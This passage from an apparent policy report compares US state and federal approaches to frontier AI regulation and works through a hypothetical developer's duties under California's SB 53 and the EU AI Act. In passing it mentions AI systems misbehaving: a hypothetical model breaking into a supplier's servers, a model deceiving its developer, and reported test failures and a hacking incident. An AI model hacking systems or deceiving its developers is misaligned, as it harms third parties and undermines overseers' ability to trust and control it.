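The accord moved the administration somewhat closer to California on audits. It left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later, and a company could meet its promise by hiring one of the verification organisations that California plans to designate. But the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing after the summer's hacking incidents.

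Newsom signed SB 947 and the rest of his final AI package the next day. WilmerHale said the two events illustrated the growing tension in American AI policy between state legislation and industry self-regulation.

### The case for one national rule

Bondi's memo quotes the administration's main argument, that state laws create "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. States passed 131 AI-related laws in 2024, up from 49 in 2023, according to Mills. A small company selling hiring software nationwide may have to write different notices for different states and keep up with every change to their laws. Even if each notice costs little, a company with ten employees has few people to do this work.

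Frontier safety laws, however, impose much less of this cost. SB 53's main duties apply only to large companies, which can reuse much of their paperwork in Illinois. The patchwork is worse for laws on how businesses use AI, such as those on hiring and dismissal, and the FRONTIER Act would not override those laws. The bill would therefore do little for the start-up in the administration's argument.

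Trump also sees AI as a race with China with no "second place". If state rules delayed American models by months, Chinese developers could catch up, and the harm to the country might outweigh any benefit to one state. But on the day he made this argument, nine months after SB 53 took effect, Trump also said that the United States was "leading by a lot". The largest developers also have to follow the AI Act if they sell in the EU, so they would still have safety paperwork without California's law.

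A better argument for a national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. Federal agencies have intelligence on foreign hackers and weapons programmes that California's emergency office lacks. Voters in other states also have no say in California's laws, even though a company may change its product nationwide to comply with them.

### The case for state action

Supporters of state laws answer that no federal law exists to replace them. Public Citizen objected to leaving oversight to a federal government that had "repeatedly failed" to pass meaningful AI protections. If Congress had suspended state laws in 2025, no federal or state rules on frontier safety would have been in force during the OpenAI and Anthropic test failures of summer 2026. State laws also let lawmakers see what works. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and Congress could learn from them before requiring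 audits nationwide.

The best reply is that Congress can set federal rules in the same statute that overrides the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would do this for frontier safety, with higher fines than SB 53 and a power to stop dangerous models. A supporter of strict regulation could reasonably accept that bill in place of SB 53.

Such an exchange is risky for the states because a future administration could enforce the federal law weakly, and California could no longer compensate with stronger rules. The bill reduces this risk by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers that break the federal rules, but they could not add requirements that Congress left out.

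### What the midterm elections change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will control them from January 2027. The existing bills expire with the old Congress, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The terms of a deal had already begun to shift in the states' favour. On 19 November, Trahan published a new summary of the FRONTIER Act in which she proposed "floor preemption", meaning the federal act would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. For example, if the act gave developers 30 days to report a safety incident, California could keep its 15-day deadline. It could not do so under the version of the bill introduced in July.

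A floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another, as when it requires faster incident reports but imposes lower fines. A court could compare the laws as a whole or rule by rule, and the two methods would probably lead to different results. Developers would still have to check each state's law, so a floor would give them less of the uniformity they want.

Trump remains president until January 2029, and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the need to survive a veto should push lawmakers towards light-touch rules. But Democrats can refuse to pass preemption that they consider too broad, and if the two sides cannot agree on a bill, California's laws stay in force.

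A federal standard is still possible because Democrats want binding safety rules, the administration wants fewer state laws, and each side can offer the other what it wants. Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026) reported that in June the White House and members of Congress were discussing limits on state AI laws in exchange for support on children's online safety. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected that the midterms could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

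Democrats could also try to repeal the December 2025 order with the GUARDRAILS Act, which Senators Chris Murphy and Brian Schatz introduced (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*). Trump would almost certainly veto it. A ban on funding the litigation task force might have a better chance if Democrats put it in a budget bill that he needed to sign.

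## What one AI company must do in California and the EU

Suppose an American developer called Larkfield has a yearly worldwide turnover of $20 billion. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ computer operations and plans to offer it as a chatbot in California and the EU from 1 June 2027. Larkfield would face the same two sets of rules as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Larkfield is well above every threshold. Its model took three times the computation that brings a developer under SB 53, and thirty times the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Its revenue is forty times California's $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer.

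The EU's threshold also catches much smaller companies. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have no duties under SB 53, but the AI Act would presume that its model posed systemic risk. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the duties that apply to such models, but they warned in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

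The Carolina Principles create no additional work for Larkfield, because they set aims for governments and contain no thresholds, forms or deadlines for companies.

### The duties side by side

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the deadlines, in days, for reporting a serious incident. The AI Act itself gives no number of days, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* shows. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the table assumes that Larkfield has signed all three. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties, but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them.

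| Duty | California | EU | Can one document serve both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Systemic risk presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no minimum revenue | Yes, one record of the computation used |
| Safety framework | Publish it, with justified redactions | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy; publish a summary where managing the risk requires it | Yes, if it covers the EU's longer list of risks |
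| Model documentation | Public transparency report by release | Detailed report to the AI Office by release, plus technical files and information for business customers | Partly; a system card covers the public part |
| Copyright and training data | Post documentation about the training data; SB 53 requires no copyright policy | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary on the Commission's template | Partly, for the training data |
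| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No |
| Outside checks | Optional for the model itself | Normally required under the Code | Possibly, if the evaluator meets both sets of rules |
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Companion chatbots that a user could take for a person | Any chatbot, unless it is obvious | Yes, one notice at the start of the chat |
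| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation of SB 53 | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Not applicable |

### The shared safety framework

Larkfield can write one framework for both regimes, but it must cover more for the EU than for California. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk broadly covers the first three. It does not cover a model that persuades millions of voters to believe a lie, because that can happen without anyone dying or losing property.

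The Code also requires Larkfield to set measurable risk levels for each of the four, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to forecast when it will reach the next one. Larkfield must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. SB 53 lets Larkfield choose its own thresholds.

California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If Larkfield publishes one framework for both California and the EU, California can also enforce any promise copied from the Code, such as giving outside experts 20 working days to test each model. A cautious lawyer might therefore keep the public document general and put the details in the copy for Brussels.

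### The reports due at release

By 1 June, Larkfield must publish the transparency report that California requires. It can include the report in its system card, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The company must also send the AI Office a much longer document called a Model Report. Under the European Commission (2025) version of the Code, the company must use this report to justify why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. The report must include the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant safety test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves.

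If Larkfield is not ready, it can send an interim report and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later, as long as the AI Office thinks Larkfield is acting in good faith. Afterwards, it must normally update the report at least every six months while the model is among its most capable on the market.

Larkfield can take much of the material for the Model Report from the system card, but the card cannot replace the report. The AI Office also receives Larkfield's development plans for the next six months, which the company would not want to publish.

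Larkfield's copyright policy must respect rights holders who have opted out of the use of their work, under the European Commission's *Article 53*. Larkfield must also use the Commission's template for the public summary of its training content, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary is meant to help people exercise their copyright and personal data rights.

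California's separate law on training data, which xAI challenged in court, makes developers post their documentation before they release a generative AI system, according to GovBuddy's digest of SB 53. Larkfield could gather the facts once and publish them in two formats. The EU duties would still apply if Larkfield made the model's weights free to download, because the Act's exemption for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk.

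### An incident on 1 September

Suppose that on 1 September 2027 Larkfield learns that its chatbot's model, already on sale in Europe, has broken into a supplier's servers. Nobody is hurt, and the damage is $2 million.

Under the Code, Larkfield has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, so its first report must reach the AI Office by 6 September. Larkfield then sends updates at least every four weeks. If it resolves the incident on 1 November, the final report is due by 31 December and must include an analysis of the cause. The Commission has published a template for these reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

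In California, Larkfield would probably have nothing to report, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion. If the model had also deceived Larkfield in the way SB 53 describes, a report would be due by 16 September.

California's deadline can also come first. If the model posed an imminent risk of death, California would require Larkfield to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours, while the Code's shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Larkfield's staff would do best to meet the earliest deadline that might apply and sort out the legal categories afterwards.

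An AI company cannot use an EU incident report to meet California's reporting requirement. SB 53 lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent incident-reporting standard, but only a US federal one.

### Outside evaluators and the chatbot's notice

The Code normally requires qualified outsiders to evaluate a model with systemic risk. Larkfield can skip this if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed, or if the company searches early and finds nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. SB 53 only requires Larkfield to describe how it uses third parties and how much they were involved.

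The cost is small for a company of this size. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 worth of model access to investigate OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. That is 0.002% of Larkfield's turnover. OpenAI provided the access free, which shows how much an investigator can depend on the company it is investigating.

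Larkfield might not be able to use one evaluation in both California and the EU, because their rules on evaluators' independence differ. California allows developers to pay their auditors, while the Code doesn't count an evaluator as independent if it depends financially on the developer. A firm that earned most of its income from Larkfield might qualify in California but not under the Code.

The AI Act requires chatbots to tell people at the start of the first conversation that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says companies should read this exception narrowly. California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025, requires a notice when a companion chatbot could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human. The line "You are chatting with an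 AI" at the top of every new conversation would meet the EU requirement and California's basic one.

If users could treat Larkfield's product as a companion, California would require a child risk assessment and a safety audit under SB 1119, in addition to a notice. A general safety evaluation done for the EU would not replace the assessment or the audit.

### What the penalties come to

The EU can fine Larkfield up to €15 million or three per cent of its annual revenue, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Larkfield's $20 billion revenue is $600 million, which it earns in about 11 days. California's maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which Larkfield earns in about 26 minutes.

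The gap widened when amendments cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, a change recorded in an analysis by the California Legislature. Some accounts still give the older figure.

California's total could exceed $1 million, because one failure can involve several violations. If Larkfield published no framework, missed an incident report and made a misleading statement about its risks, the state could seek up to $3 million. Matching the EU ceiling would take 600 violations, each at the maximum penalty. SB 53 does not specify whether a document missing for 90 days counts as one violation or many.

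The actual fine may be lower than either maximum. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires fines to be proportionate, so filing a report three weeks late should bring a much smaller fine than hiding a dangerous fault for a year. In early December 2026, the OpenAI and Anthropic cases were still at the stage of written questions, so companies had no earlier fine to use as a guide.

Larkfield's board could estimate the risk by multiplying the likely fine by its probability. A 5% chance of a $60 million fine, for example, would have an expected cost of $3 million. These figures are invented, but they show why a maximum fine of $600 million need not justify spending close to that much on compliance.

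A restriction on sales might worry the board more than a fine. If the EU brought in a fifth of Larkfield's turnover, or $4 billion a year, removing the product from the EU market for 60 days would cost about $660 million in sales, more than the largest possible fine. SB 53 gives California no power to restrict sales.

### Who signed the Code and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include most of the large Western developers, IBM, and smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias, but no large Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright rules.

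In July 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said Meta would not sign the Code because it created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta may be right that some individual measures go beyond the Act, which does not mention five random samples or a 20-day test. But the Code is voluntary, so Meta was free to refuse those measures.

Companies that signed the Code could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Article 101 requires the Commission to take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine, but does not require it to reduce the fine. If a company signed the Code and then ignored its commitments, they might count against it.

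Bertuzzi also reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta's refusal suggests that the companies had a choice, although an uncomfortable one for a company that wanted to avoid extra questions.

### The frameworks that developers have published

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* reported on 19 December 2025 that Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53. Anthropic said its Frontier Compliance Framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document.

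This arrangement lets Anthropic promise more in the voluntary policy than the law requires. Readers then have to check which document a promise is in, because California clearly can enforce the framework a company publishes under SB 53 but might not be able to enforce a voluntary policy.

Other leading developers also had frameworks before SB 53 took effect. A Future of Life Institute (2025) comparison of frameworks with the EU Code lists those of OpenAI (April 2025), Meta (July), xAI (August) and Google DeepMind (September), but none for the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI published its version before the Code was final.

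### Changed and withheld products

The evidence that these rules have changed companies' documents is stronger than the evidence that they have changed products. Anthropic said in July 2026 that it was preparing to comply with the laws on marking AI-generated content by their deadlines, which implies some technical changes. No well-documented case has emerged of a leading developer withholding a model because of SB 53 or the AI Act's duties on systemic risk.

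Companies have withheld AI products from Europe in disputes over laws other than the AI Act. Apple's decision on Siri AI concerned the Digital Markets Act. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 under a licence that denied people and companies based in the EU rights to the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. Meta had earlier blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation for a similar decision. The AI Act's model duties had not started when Llama 4 was released, and Meta was also in a long dispute over EU data protection law, so the AI Act was at most one of several causes.

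### Whether strict rules spread through global products

In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules to other countries through companies. A company must follow a large, strict market's rules to keep selling there. If making two versions of a product costs more than applying the strict rule everywhere, the company sells the strict version worldwide, and people elsewhere get the same protection even if their own laws don't require it.

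The cost of making a second version therefore matters most. Suppose it would cost Larkfield $500 million to train a separate model for Europe but only $5 million to build separate filters and notices. Larkfield would train one model for everyone. If European rules led it to remove certain books from the training data, users in Texas would also get a model trained without those books. But Larkfield could easily show the AI notice only to users in Europe.

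Safety tests for the European launch should also affect customers outside the EU, as training choices do. If outside experts find before that launch that the model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and Larkfield retrains it, every customer gets the safer model. Customers do not see the Model Report, because the AI Office keeps it confidential.

#### Evidence that the rules are spreading

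Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its framework listed cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, the company's description of the same framework also included harmful manipulation, which the EU Code names and SB 53 does not. Anthropic did not give a reason for the change, but EU rules are a likely one. The framework covers the models that the company sells everywhere.

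Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months, which is close to the Code's six-month update schedule. This is weaker evidence, because Anthropic presents the reports as voluntary.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a model document for developers, draws mainly on the EU Code. Any developer that copied it would adopt European ideas about risk, perhaps without having read the Code. Illinois copied most of SB 53, but that rule spread through legislation, whereas Bradford's effect works through companies.

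CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing. If so, companies that follow it must be changing their practices. CSET added the condition that developers adopt the Code widely, and most large Western ones have since signed. Signing does not prove that a company has changed its practices, and outsiders cannot read the reports that would show whether it has.

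#### Evidence that practice came first

Many of the rules required what leading companies were already doing. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in September 2023, two years before SB 53, and said that much of its compliance framework grew out of practices it had followed for years. In SB 53's findings, the legislature also described published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice, but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

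The EU Code also drew on comments from the companies, so the companies and the rules influenced each other. The laws' main effect on these developers may be to stop them from quietly dropping a practice when competition gets harder, the benefit Anthropic claimed for SB 53. That would improve safety, but it would be hard to see by comparing documents from before and after the law.

#### Where the effect stops

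The effect is weakest where a company can easily separate its markets or leave one of them, as Meta did with a few sentences in its Llama 4 licence. Chinese developers that sell mostly at home have little reason to publish a framework for California, though the Commission has sent some of them questions they must answer. Governments can also relax strict rules before they spread, as the EU did when it postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027.

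Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026) called Brussels the world's top AI regulator on the day its enforcement powers began. That may fairly describe its legal powers, but it does not show that companies elsewhere follow its rules.

A developer's size also affects whether it stays in the EU. If EU compliance cost $50 million a year, Larkfield would pay it to protect $4 billion in sales. A developer with $2 million in European sales would leave even if compliance cost it only $3 million, and its customers in other countries would keep using a model that had never met the EU's rules.
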